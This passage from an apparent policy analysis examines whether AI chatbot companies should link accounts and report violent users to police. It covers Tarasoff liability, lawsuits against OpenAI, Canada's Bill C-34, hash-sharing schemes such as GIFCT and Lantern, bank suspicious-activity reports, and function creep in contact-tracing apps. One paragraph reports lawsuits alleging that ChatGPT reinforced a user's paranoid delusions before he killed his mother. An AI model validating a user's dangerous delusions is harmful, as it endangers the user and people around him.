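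California has since narrowed the duty. Under a statute first passed in 1985, therapists can be liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and they can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to inform the victim and the police. Other states have different rules, and the Supreme Court of Texas declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999).

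A chatbot company isn't a therapist, so a court would have to find that it has some other special relationship with its users. A plaintiff could point out that people confide in assistants much as they do in therapists, and that operators employ trained staff to read alarming chats and decide what to do. In 2018 California's Supreme Court extended special relationships to universities and their students, holding that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom.

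The company could reply that it has never examined the user, that it has little control over him, and that no professional standard exists for predicting violence from typed messages. It could cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) in support. A man had died after buying drugs through someone he met on a website, and a federal appeals court found that the site owed him no duty to warn, in part because it had no special relationship with its users. But an assistant that answers users at length about their plans differs considerably from a website that only connects people.

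*Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) is more useful to a plaintiff. Two men used a modelling website to find women, whom they drugged and raped. One victim sued the website's owner, alleging that it knew about the men and hadn't warned its users. The company relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The appeals court held that the law didn't block the claim, because the victim was suing over the failure to warn, not over anything posted on the site. The court didn't decide whether the company had a duty to warn.

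A California appeals court has accepted that a therapist may learn of a patient's threat from someone else. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), the patient's father told the therapist, and the court treated this as a communication from the patient. But the father was a close relative trying to help with the treatment. User A is user B's accuser, and she was talking to an assistant about her own problems without meaning to tell B's "therapist" anything.

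Even a broad reading of *Tarasoff* wouldn't oblige a company to search for such a match. A therapist has to use reasonable skill with the information the therapy produces, and no court has expected one to search other patients' files for the same name. But if a company's software did find a match, the company would find it hard to argue later that it couldn't have foreseen the danger, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to look. If legislators want companies to make narrow comparisons, they should ensure that companies that do so carefully aren't left worse off than companies that avoid finding out.

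### The suits against OpenAI

The courts may soon have to decide how far these duties extend. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that families of the Tumbler Ridge victims are suing OpenAI. According to a headline in Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*, their lawyer expects them to seek US$1 billion.

If the plaintiffs can prove that OpenAI's safety team had judged the threat credible, that would help them show that the company recognised the danger, which is one of the hardest parts of a *Tarasoff* claim. They would still have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who had never used its service, and that a report would probably have prevented the deaths. The victims were in Canada and the company is in California, so a court may also have to decide whose law applies.

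Other suits are mainly about what the chatbot said. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025, sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid belief that she was plotting against him. The North Carolina suit over a woman's alleged plan to murder her husband is similar. Plaintiffs in these cases can argue that a defective product made the danger worse, without having to establish a duty to report anyone.

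None of these claims depends on comparing different people's conversations, but the Tumbler Ridge case could still influence whether companies link accounts. If a jury decided that OpenAI should have noticed a banned user's return, every operator would have a financial reason to get better at matching accounts. If the jury faulted OpenAI only for deciding not to call the police, operators would have a reason to report more users, including more harmless ones.

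### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, four months after the shooting. It covers large chatbot services as well as social media. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, which could fine a company up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for breaking the rules, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026).

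Before the government published the bill, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist warned against this kind of extension in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. He argued that chats with an assistant are more like private messages than public posts, and that a system for reporting dangerous users would almost inevitably require companies to analyse private conversations. An earlier bill had excluded private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content.

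*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) keeps only part of this protection. Under section 12, operators still do not have to search proactively for harmful content. But the exclusion for private messages in section 11 covers social media and certain other online services, not chatbots.

Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to crisis help that is available at that moment and includes human contact. To do this, software has to examine every conversation for such statements, regardless of section 12's provisions on searching, but it doesn't have to compare different users' conversations. Section 51 wouldn't apply to users A and B because neither expresses an intention to hurt anyone.

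The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* doesn't require companies to call the police, though many people assume that it must after Tumbler Ridge. Section 58 requires each operator to submit a safety plan that describes the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police of a risk of death or serious injury. A company with no criteria could comply by saying so. The bill also lists special duties for chatbot services, and reporting users isn't one of them.

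The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each. The published version must omit the circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation. The public would usually still learn how many people a company had reported, and to which police forces, which is more than OpenAI revealed when it announced its 200 referrals. A company could try to keep the criteria out of the published version by calling them confidential technical information, and the regulator should resist this.

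Section 17 is the closest the bill comes to a reporting duty. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when operators "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" one, and because few users are dangerous, operators could end up reporting a great many harmless people. The guidelines wouldn't be binding, but a court might use them to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care.

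The government could also add duties later without a new act. Section 52 requires operators to implement any measures that regulations prescribe for cases where a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. These could conceivably include telling the police. Requiring operators to do so would raise constitutional questions, because Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, like the American Fourth Amendment, protects people against unreasonable searches. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026) already lists this protection among the rights the bill engages.

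The details may change. According to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), members of Parliament have defended leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations, including how many users a chatbot must have before the duties apply. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that, as of 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The committee has mostly debated a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech.

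When the federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, presented the findings on OpenAI's training data in May, he called the duty to disclose risks to the authorities "a separate issue" that Parliament might take up. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating OpenAI in connection with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In October the commissioner's office announced that OpenAI was challenging an order to produce documents. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

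## What have platforms and banks learned from pooling risk signals?

Online platforms and banks have pooled information about suspected wrongdoing for years. Some share only digital fingerprints of files that reviewers have examined, while others share details about people they suspect.

| Scheme | What companies share | What leads to action | Who checks | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of known child abuse images | Fingerprints of files | An upload matches the list | Analysts, before listing an image | Police can't tell which reports are urgent |
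| Terrorist content database | Fingerprints of files | An upload matches, and the company decides it breaks its rules | Each company | Disputes over what belongs in it |
| Lantern, for child exploitation | Links, fingerprints, keywords and some account details | A company finds a violation on its own service | Staff at both the sender and the recipient | Mistakes could spread, and nobody publishes an error rate |
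| Takedowns of account networks | Technical clues | Accounts behave alike | The company's investigators | Outsiders can't check the conclusions |
| Bank reports | Customers' names and transactions | Bank staff suspect a crime | The bank, then sometimes the police | Many reports lead nowhere, and customers lose accounts without explanation |

### Matching known images

A hash is a string of numbers that software computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. A company can therefore check uploads against hashes of known child abuse images without keeping the images.

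A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies of a picture, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture does, so it can also find copies that someone has resized or compressed. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook developed, turns a picture into 256 ones and zeros, and software commonly treats two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in at most 31 places. If the digits were random, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 places, with a standard deviation of 8, so a difference of 31 or less would almost never happen by chance. Real pictures aren't random, and different pictures that look alike can occasionally match, but mistakes are far rarer than with software that interprets what people write.

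The best-known list comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house to which American companies must report such material when they find it. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to use them. The same material circulates for years. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over two decades.

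NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all of them from companies. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The number of reports a company files may have little to do with how much it helps. NCMEC linked 1.5 million of its 2025 reports to generative AI, but 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had found suspected material in AI training data. Amazon's reports contained nothing the police could act on. In about 133,000 others, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the company gave too little information to show how anyone had used AI. NCMEC also named twelve companies, including the chatbot makers Character Technologies and X.AI, because more than half of their 2025 reports didn't show where the offence had happened. OpenAI was not among them, and X.AI's reports improved in early 2026.

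Police can't tell from an accurate match whom to investigate first. *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a Stanford Internet Observatory study, draws on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and charities. An officer might have two reports, each about a person who uploaded one known image. One may lead nowhere and the other to a child the uploader is abusing, but nothing in either report indicates which. Techdirt quotes the study's estimate that 5% to 7.6% of reports in the United States lead to an arrest. Many interviewees still thought the system was enormously valuable because some of those arrests stop ongoing abuse.

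### The father whom Google reported

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin to track the problem. His wife then called a nurse, who asked for pictures before a video appointment. The father's phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers, and Google disabled his account two days after he took them. The father, called Mark in The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), lost his email, his contacts and the record of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company.

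Mark's photographs were new, so they couldn't have matched a list of known images. But Google had trained software to recognise abuse in new images, which can help find children whom nobody else knows are in danger. The software flagged the photographs, and Google's human moderators, who couldn't tell from the pictures why he had taken them, agreed that they broke the rules.

The San Francisco police obtained everything in Mark's Google account and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to contact him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account. Its reviewers had found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember the video, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

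The digital rights group EFF objected that Google's employees had looked through his entire collection of family photographs. The video they found was a second signal, but it was poor confirmation of the first, because an ordinary family with a small child could easily produce both. The reviewers also had reason to suspect him before they found the video.

A father in Texas had the same experience that weekend, and the police cleared him too. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that neither man recovered his account, although one retrieved some of his data from the police. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021. Two known mistakes can't establish an error rate, especially since people wrongly accused of child abuse have good reason to keep quiet.

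Human review is the usual safeguard against software errors, but the reviewers missed this one because they lacked the same information the software did. The police then found that information, but Google had no effective way to use it. The mistake could also have spread to other companies, because NCMEC adds newly reported abuse images to its shared list. When Mark's wife learned this, she deleted the photographs from her iPhone for fear that Apple would flag her too.

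### A database of terrorist material

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017, maintains a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it had 39 members at the end of 2025. Anthropic joined that year, and X, one of the founders, left. Anthropic isn't on GIFCT's list of companies that use the database or are connecting to it. Those companies mostly deal with material that users post for others to see.

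The database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, because altered copies of one picture or video can have different hashes. When an upload matches a hash, each company checks it against its own rules and decides what to do, so removal isn't automatic.

Members can record whether they agree with a hash's label, but only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback. Nearly all of it was favourable, which is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the other 98% because members may not choose which hashes to check at random. Some companies remove a hash once their retention period ends and they no longer have the original file, which is sensible because nobody can check whether the hash belongs in the database without it.

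The main dispute has been over what counts as terrorism. GIFCT originally accepted only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which covers Al-Qaida and Islamic State. *Human Rights Assessment* (2021), by BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on their social impact, found that countries' failure to agree on a definition of terrorism had contributed to a disproportionate focus on Islamist groups. EFF, which calls GIFCT a "content cartel", argues that because of this focus, its mistakes harm Muslim and Arab users most.

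GIFCT responded partly by broadening its database. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that it would include attackers' manifestos and other material from white supremacists and far-right militias. This made the database less one-sided, but it also let more kinds of speech trigger a match. A year earlier, CDT's *Civil society letter to Nick Rasmussen* (2020), addressed to GIFCT's director, had complained that the database was growing while the public learned little about it, and that governments had seats on GIFCT's advisory committee.

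A hash also can't show why someone posts a file. A video of a killing may have the same hash whether a supporter shares it to celebrate or a human rights lawyer preserves it as evidence. Of the labelled hashes in the database, about three quarters are marked as glorifying terrorism and only 2% as an imminent, credible threat. An operator that looked for similar material in private chats would mostly find people reading about terrorism, including students and frightened relatives.

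### How Lantern passes on a suspicion

GIFCT's database contains no user data, but companies can use Lantern to share information about people. The Tech Coalition, an industry association that works against online child exploitation, launched Lantern in 2023. An offender may meet a child in a game, move to a messaging app and demand money through a payment service, so each company sees only one step.

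Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes how companies share signals through Lantern. When a company's investigator confirms that an account has broken the company's rules on child exploitation, the company acts against the account. It may then upload a signal, which can be a web link, a hash, a keyword, a prompt for an AI system, or information about an account, such as a username. The company adds at least one label from a common list. Sharing must be lawful, consistent with the company's public privacy policy, and necessary and proportionate to the suspected violation.

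Under Lantern, other companies can look for the same link or username on their own services. If they find it, their staff must investigate and may act only if they identify a breach of their company's own rules, so a signal can't close an account automatically.

This second investigation is justified because two strangers may have the same username on different services, or a criminal may have taken over an innocent person's account. Someone who sends an illegal image may also be a victim under threat. Since 2025, Lantern has had stricter rules for suspects who are children. Senders must take extra care to establish why sharing is necessary, and may pass the signal only to the company directly involved.

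The second investigation also affects how much evidence the bans provide. Suppose one company bans a man by mistake and shares his username, and a second company bans him because of that signal. A third company now sees two bans but has only one piece of evidence. The second ban adds evidence only if the second company found something in its own records.

Lantern seems to work well when a recipient can do that. In one case, Meta shared signals about people apparently trading abuse material. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 connected accounts that seemed to be buying or selling such material. Payment records alone would hardly have revealed what the payments were for. Police later made several arrests in an investigation that Meta's information had contributed to.

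Another case involved a problem similar to the one at Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI missed a banned user's second account. Meta shared signals about a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced girls into producing abuse material. Roblox, a gaming platform, used the signals to find other accounts belonging to a user it had already banned for child exploitation. Linking these accounts supported Roblox's earlier decision and didn't require it to compare unrelated people's conversations.

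### What Lantern's figures can and can't tell us

Companies shared 983,602 signals in 2025.

| Type of signal | Number in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web links | 574,702 | 58.4% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 37.5% |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3.3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

Fewer than 1% of signals concerned a particular account, so Lantern is mostly another way to share known material. This limits both the damage to privacy and Lantern's ability to follow offenders between services. The Tech Coalition wants companies to share more account information again and to send several details about the same suspect, which should make it easier to find the right person.

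The companies reported that this led them to act against 31,504 accounts (31,485 elsewhere in the same report), 27,646 links and 17,778 pieces of content in 2025. These actions are in addition to anything the original sender did. The counts can't be turned into a success rate, because one link may lead to dozens of accounts, and a signal from an earlier year may lead to action in 2025.

Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* lists 102,082 accounts for 2024, so the number fell by more than two thirds while companies shared more signals. The fall may mean that many signals were out of date by the time anyone checked them. It may also mean little, because companies report results voluntarily and keep changing how they count. Twenty-six of the 31 members supplied figures for 2025.

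The Tech Coalition doesn't publish how many signals proved wrong or how many users successfully appealed. Companies withdrew 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 with account information, but a company may withdraw a signal because its retention period has ended. Lantern keeps only the date and type of each withdrawn signal, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether its mistakes are rare.

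The Tech Coalition paid BSR to assess the risks before the launch. BSR warned that signals lose context when they move between companies, and that a person wrongly suspected by one company could lose access to several services. It also thought the law might undermine the rule against automatic action. A company that receives a signal and does nothing may fear that a court will later hold it responsible, so it could start acting on every signal instead of investigating. The European duty to report threats to life, which depends on what a company is aware of, could tempt an AI company to do the same.

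BSR recommended an advisory board, better quality checks and, once Lantern was more established, outside audits and access for researchers. Participants at a meeting described in Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* wanted companies to publish totals and also explain how they handle errors. These requests seem modest, given that people can be accused of child abuse through such a system without their knowledge.

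Lantern members may not accept signals directly from government officials, and must disclose any government request or attempt to gain access within 14 days. These rules protect users, and probably prosecutions too, since an American court may exclude evidence if companies were searching on the government's behalf.

### Networks of accounts that behave alike

AI companies already look for groups of accounts with the same habits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company banned a small set of ChatGPT accounts that it thought probably originated in China. Their users wrote prompts in Chinese, worked mainly during Chinese business hours and hid their locations. They asked about US citizens and federal buildings, and drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They used the simplified characters of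 mainland China instead of the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong.

Language and working hours are extremely weak evidence, because they fit hundreds of millions of people. The supposed employer is much better evidence, since very few accounts would write on behalf of the same obscure firm. But colleagues at a real consultancy would also share an employer, hours and language, so the evidence of wrongdoing had to come from what the accounts were asking for.

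OpenAI had firmer evidence against a group posing as lawyers who recovered money for fraud victims. Its investigators looked outside ChatGPT and found unlicensed law firms and street addresses that didn't seem to exist. The FBI and at least one real firm had also warned the public about the scam. OpenAI admits it couldn't verify how much money the group took, because its main source was what the scammers typed.

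Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes a much larger operation. It accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with Claude, an average of under 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

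One typical prompt, which any office worker might write, asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. Anthropic became suspicious because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It found this pattern by comparing content across accounts, and could not have seen it in any single one.

To work out who was responsible, Anthropic linked accounts by their shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and related network addresses. Other companies had also seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced some of the accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. An operator can evidently identify people who have tried hard to hide, and could use the same methods to identify a dissident or a whistleblower.

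Mistakes were possible here too. Resellers controlled many of the accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, who would have lost access as well. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind its accusation. It shared technical clues with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, so its judgment could affect accounts elsewhere.

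Networks like these have to repeat the same activity, because copying a model takes millions of answers and a scam centre needs a steady supply of victims. But a person planning an attack may need to ask only one question.

### What banks report

Banks have the longest experience of reporting customers on suspicion. In the United States, a bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves certain crimes. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the relevant facts. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and enters a database that investigators can search. The bank doesn't have to prove anything, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.

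FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year. Banks can face very large penalties for failing to report but lose little by filing an unnecessary report, so they have a strong incentive to report when in doubt.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In a year, the banks' software and staff produced about 16 million alerts, and the banks filed around 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank among those that kept records, 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. That is very roughly one inquiry for every 600 alerts.

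The institute wants lighter rules, and its measure understates the reports' usefulness because investigators can read them without contacting anyone. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that about 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports from financial institutions in investigations between 2015 and 2018, though that figure also counts use of routine reports of large cash transactions. A report that seems pointless when a bank files it may become valuable years later, once police have a suspect, but the same reasoning would justify keeping almost any information about anybody.

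Banks can also share suspicions with one another. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, protects financial institutions that exchange information about possible money laundering or terrorism. They may use what they learn to decide whether to keep a customer. Three financial institutions had joined Lantern by the end of 2025. Western Union said Lantern's signals about sexual blackmail were particularly useful because the police sent very few leads on the subject.

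Singapore has a more structured system. Since April 2024, six large banks have been able to exchange customer information through COSMIC, a platform run by the central bank. A bank may ask about a customer whose behaviour shows enough warning signs, but needs stronger signs before volunteering information to others. It must also make its own assessment of the customer. In 2020, five Dutch banks set up a broader system, a company that would search their combined payments for suspicious patterns. They began to wind it down in 2024 because new EU rules restricted that kind of pooling.

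Customers bear much of the harm from mistakes. An American bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a report, because a guilty person could move the money or destroy evidence. If the bank later closes the account, it often gives no reason. *Why Banks Are Suddenly Closing Down Customer Accounts* (Ron Lieber and Tara Siegel Bernard, The New York Times, 2023) describes people who lost accounts this way and couldn't find out what they had supposedly done. An innocent shopkeeper who handles a lot of cash can lose an account without being asked for an explanation that might take five minutes.

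Britain has tried to limit this. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice before closing an account and explain why. The rules exempt cases where the bank suspects serious crime or where explaining would break the law, so they may help customers least when a bank has acted on a suspicion.

### From files and payments to conversations

Hash matching is reliable because people can agree in advance that a particular image is illegal, whoever has it. There is no equivalent list of sentences that reliably identify a future murderer. The method also works on text that attackers reuse, such as a known jailbreak or a prompt for copying Claude, because an operator can recognise the text without guessing what the user intends. Companies can even do the matching without seeing which accounts are involved.

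An AI company could also follow Lantern's order of events when it looks for new accounts belonging to someone it has banned for planning violence. Under Lantern, a company first confirms a violation, then shares a narrow signal, and the recipient checks its own evidence before acting. But Lantern's rules would not permit a match between the woman who says her former partner threatened her and the man who asks when her shift ends. No reviewer has confirmed her accusation, and his questions may not break any rule.

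Signals about violence are also harder to check than signals about child exploitation. A company warned that a user may be exploiting children can look for illegal images or messages to children, and finding them largely confirms the warning. A company warned that a user may be planning an attack may find only homework and recipes. That wouldn't show the user was harmless, so a cautious reviewer might keep the user under suspicion indefinitely.

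Unless a court order or a particular law forbids it, AI companies can tell users what they have concluded and ask for an explanation, rather than keep it secret as banks do. They might reasonably wait if the police are about to act or a warning would put someone in danger. In other cases, a person such as Mark could show the company the doctor's messages, and the company could then correct its records and withdraw any signal it had sent to others.

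## How do safety databases come to serve other purposes?

An operator that bans people for planning murder has a good reason to keep some record of them, because otherwise it can't recognise them when they open new accounts. The same record could help it find people who harass others, help the police find witnesses, or help an insurer avoid risky customers. Function creep is the use of a system or its data beyond its original purpose.

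*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's proper purpose that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Each step looks small, but together they produce a different system, which people might have rejected if asked. An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objects that such definitions treat function creep as an exception, when algorithmic systems normally work by finding new functions. If that is right, an operator should plan for later uses before building the system.

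### How a narrow system could widen

A system might link accounts only after reviewers confirm that a user threatened to murder someone. It would store the user's device and payment details for one year, and the operator would use them only to ban the person again.

The operator might add new categories of harm. A system that can recognise a returning would-be murderer can also recognise a stalker or someone who blackmails children, and the operator would find it hard to justify not using it for them. It might later add drug dealers and people who insult politicians. GIFCT's database of terrorist material, which at first covered groups on a United Nations list, expanded in this way for a good reason. Critics of Apple's abandoned plan to check iPhone photos against a list of child abuse images feared that governments would demand that other pictures be added.

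The threshold for inclusion could also fall. If reviewers decided that a user's threats weren't quite credible and the user then killed someone, the operator would be under great pressure to include everyone who writes similar messages. Newspapers report murders by people who fell below a strict threshold, but they seldom hear about harmless people who are included under a looser one.

Other AI companies might want the list so they could refuse the same customers, and schools and employers might want it to screen applicants. Once they had copies, the operator would have little control over how they used them.

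Keeping records longer is also easy to justify, since someone banned at 18 might return at 25. But a record kept for ten years is available for any purpose someone thinks of in that time.

Finally, a court or a government could compel the operator to hand over the data. A father in a custody dispute might demand his former wife's record, for example. The operator wouldn't have to change the system, or even approve of the new use.

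The effects of these changes multiply. Suppose the original system adds 1,000 people a year and keeps each record for one year, so it holds about 1,000 people at any time. Adding three more categories of the same size would bring the total to 4,000. A threshold that admits five times as many people would raise it to 20,000, and keeping each record for five years would raise it to 100,000. No single change increased the list more than fivefold, but together they made it a hundred times as long, and most people on it are there on weaker evidence than the first 1,000 were.

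### Singapore's contact-tracing app

Singapore's government launched an app called TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. Phones running the app exchanged Bluetooth signals, and each phone kept an encrypted record of the phones it had detected, which it deleted after 25 days. The health ministry received the record only if the phone's owner tested positive. On 5 June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, told Parliament, "This data is only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, 2020, *TraceTogether Programme (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*).

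Seven months later another member of Parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the home affairs ministry that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The next day, with 78% of residents already enrolled, Balakrishnan (2021) had to explain his earlier promise. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," he said in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data (Speech by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*.

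Nobody had changed the app, and the police power was already law when Balakrishnan made his promise, so the promise was wrong from the start. The government then revised an older description of the programme, MDDI's *Factsheet* (2020), now on the website of Singapore's digital ministry, and added a note dating the change. In SNDGO's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government's digital office admitted the error and promised a law.

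Parliament passed the law in February 2021. According to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), it limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug crimes punishable by death. The limits applied even where other laws allowed wider use. An official who misused the data could go to prison for two years, and the government had to delete the data once the pandemic was over.

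Some members wanted the police to be able to use the data for molestation and offences against vulnerable people too. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, agreed that the data would help to solve those crimes, but refused to add them because they were less serious than the seven categories on the list. People with decent motives were therefore pressing to widen the list before the law had passed.

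In practice, the police had requested the data only once by April 2022, according to Shanmugam (2022), *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*. That request concerned a murder in May 2020 and produced nothing useful because the suspect hadn't installed the app.

The government deleted the data by 1 February 2024, except for the data from the murder case. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the police will keep that data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence. This is a little odd, since Tan had said that the police obtained nothing useful. In *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency*, Chng (2024) argued for an audit of the deletion.

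### Limits that held, and some that didn't

Australia passed a law to protect the data from its own app, COVIDSafe, within three weeks of launching it in April 2020. The Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* (2020) made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the data for anything except contact tracing and a few supporting tasks, such as keeping the system secure. The act made no exception for ordinary criminal investigations and cancelled any other Australian law that conflicted with its prohibitions, so a general police power like Singapore's couldn't override it. The act also criminalized keeping the uploaded data abroad and requiring anyone to use the app.

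The limits seem to have held. The Australian privacy commissioner's office (OAIC) found that the health department had deleted everything in the central store (*Report under Part VIIIA of the Privacy Act 1988*, 2022). The inspector of the intelligence agencies found no evidence that any of them had deliberately accessed or used the data. The commissioner concluded that the protections had been effective (OAIC statement, 2022).

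The commissioner's office did find 20 medium and 23 low privacy risks in how state health authorities handled the data. Intelligence agencies had also collected some of it by accident, for example while executing warrants, according to iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*. The app also achieved little, as the headline of Information Age's *10m COVIDSafe app pings just 779 cases* suggests, so its data may not have been very tempting to use for other purposes.

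Western Australia had a separate app, SafeWA, which recorded visits to shops and other venues. The federal act didn't cover it. The state had told the public that SafeWA was only for contact tracing, although the app's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the police. According to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*, the police obtained orders for data in investigations that ranged from a murder to an assault that cut someone's lip. The health department complied with three orders, though it isn't clear which investigations they concerned. iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data* reports that the government asked the police to stop and they refused. The state then quickly passed a law to stop them.

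A general power to demand evidence applies to each new database unless a law excludes it. Detectives would be far more interested in an AI company's list of people who had threatened murder than in a record of who had visited a café, and the company's privacy policy couldn't exempt the list from a court order.

### What people stop reading

People who think someone may be watching may avoid certain subjects. Researchers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because it consists of things people didn't do. An unusual opportunity to measure it came in June 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor. The documents described the US National Security Agency's huge internet surveillance programmes.

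Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared views of 48 English Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures. The articles matched terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". They had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. After the disclosures, average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

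Comparing two averages can mislead if readership was already changing, so Penney fitted a model called an interrupted time series:

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the disclosures) + error

Here *Y*ₜ is the number of views in month *t*, and β₀ is the starting level. β₁ measures the existing trend, β₂ the sudden change in June 2013, and β₃ any change in the trend after that. A chilling effect should make β₂ negative, and one that grew over time should make β₃ negative too.

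Penney first estimated a sudden loss of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May. But wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014, which distorted the trends. Without that article, the loss was 693,617 views, or about 24%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092. Overall Wikipedia views dropped by about 15% that June, so fear of surveillance might explain roughly 10 percentage points of the loss.

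*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised the method but found a weakness. The counts for the 48 articles covered only desktop computers, while Penney's figures for the whole of Wikipedia covered all devices, so the two weren't directly comparable. Readers were gradually moving to phones, which could easily explain a slow decline in the desktop counts over the following year but could hardly explain a large drop in one month.

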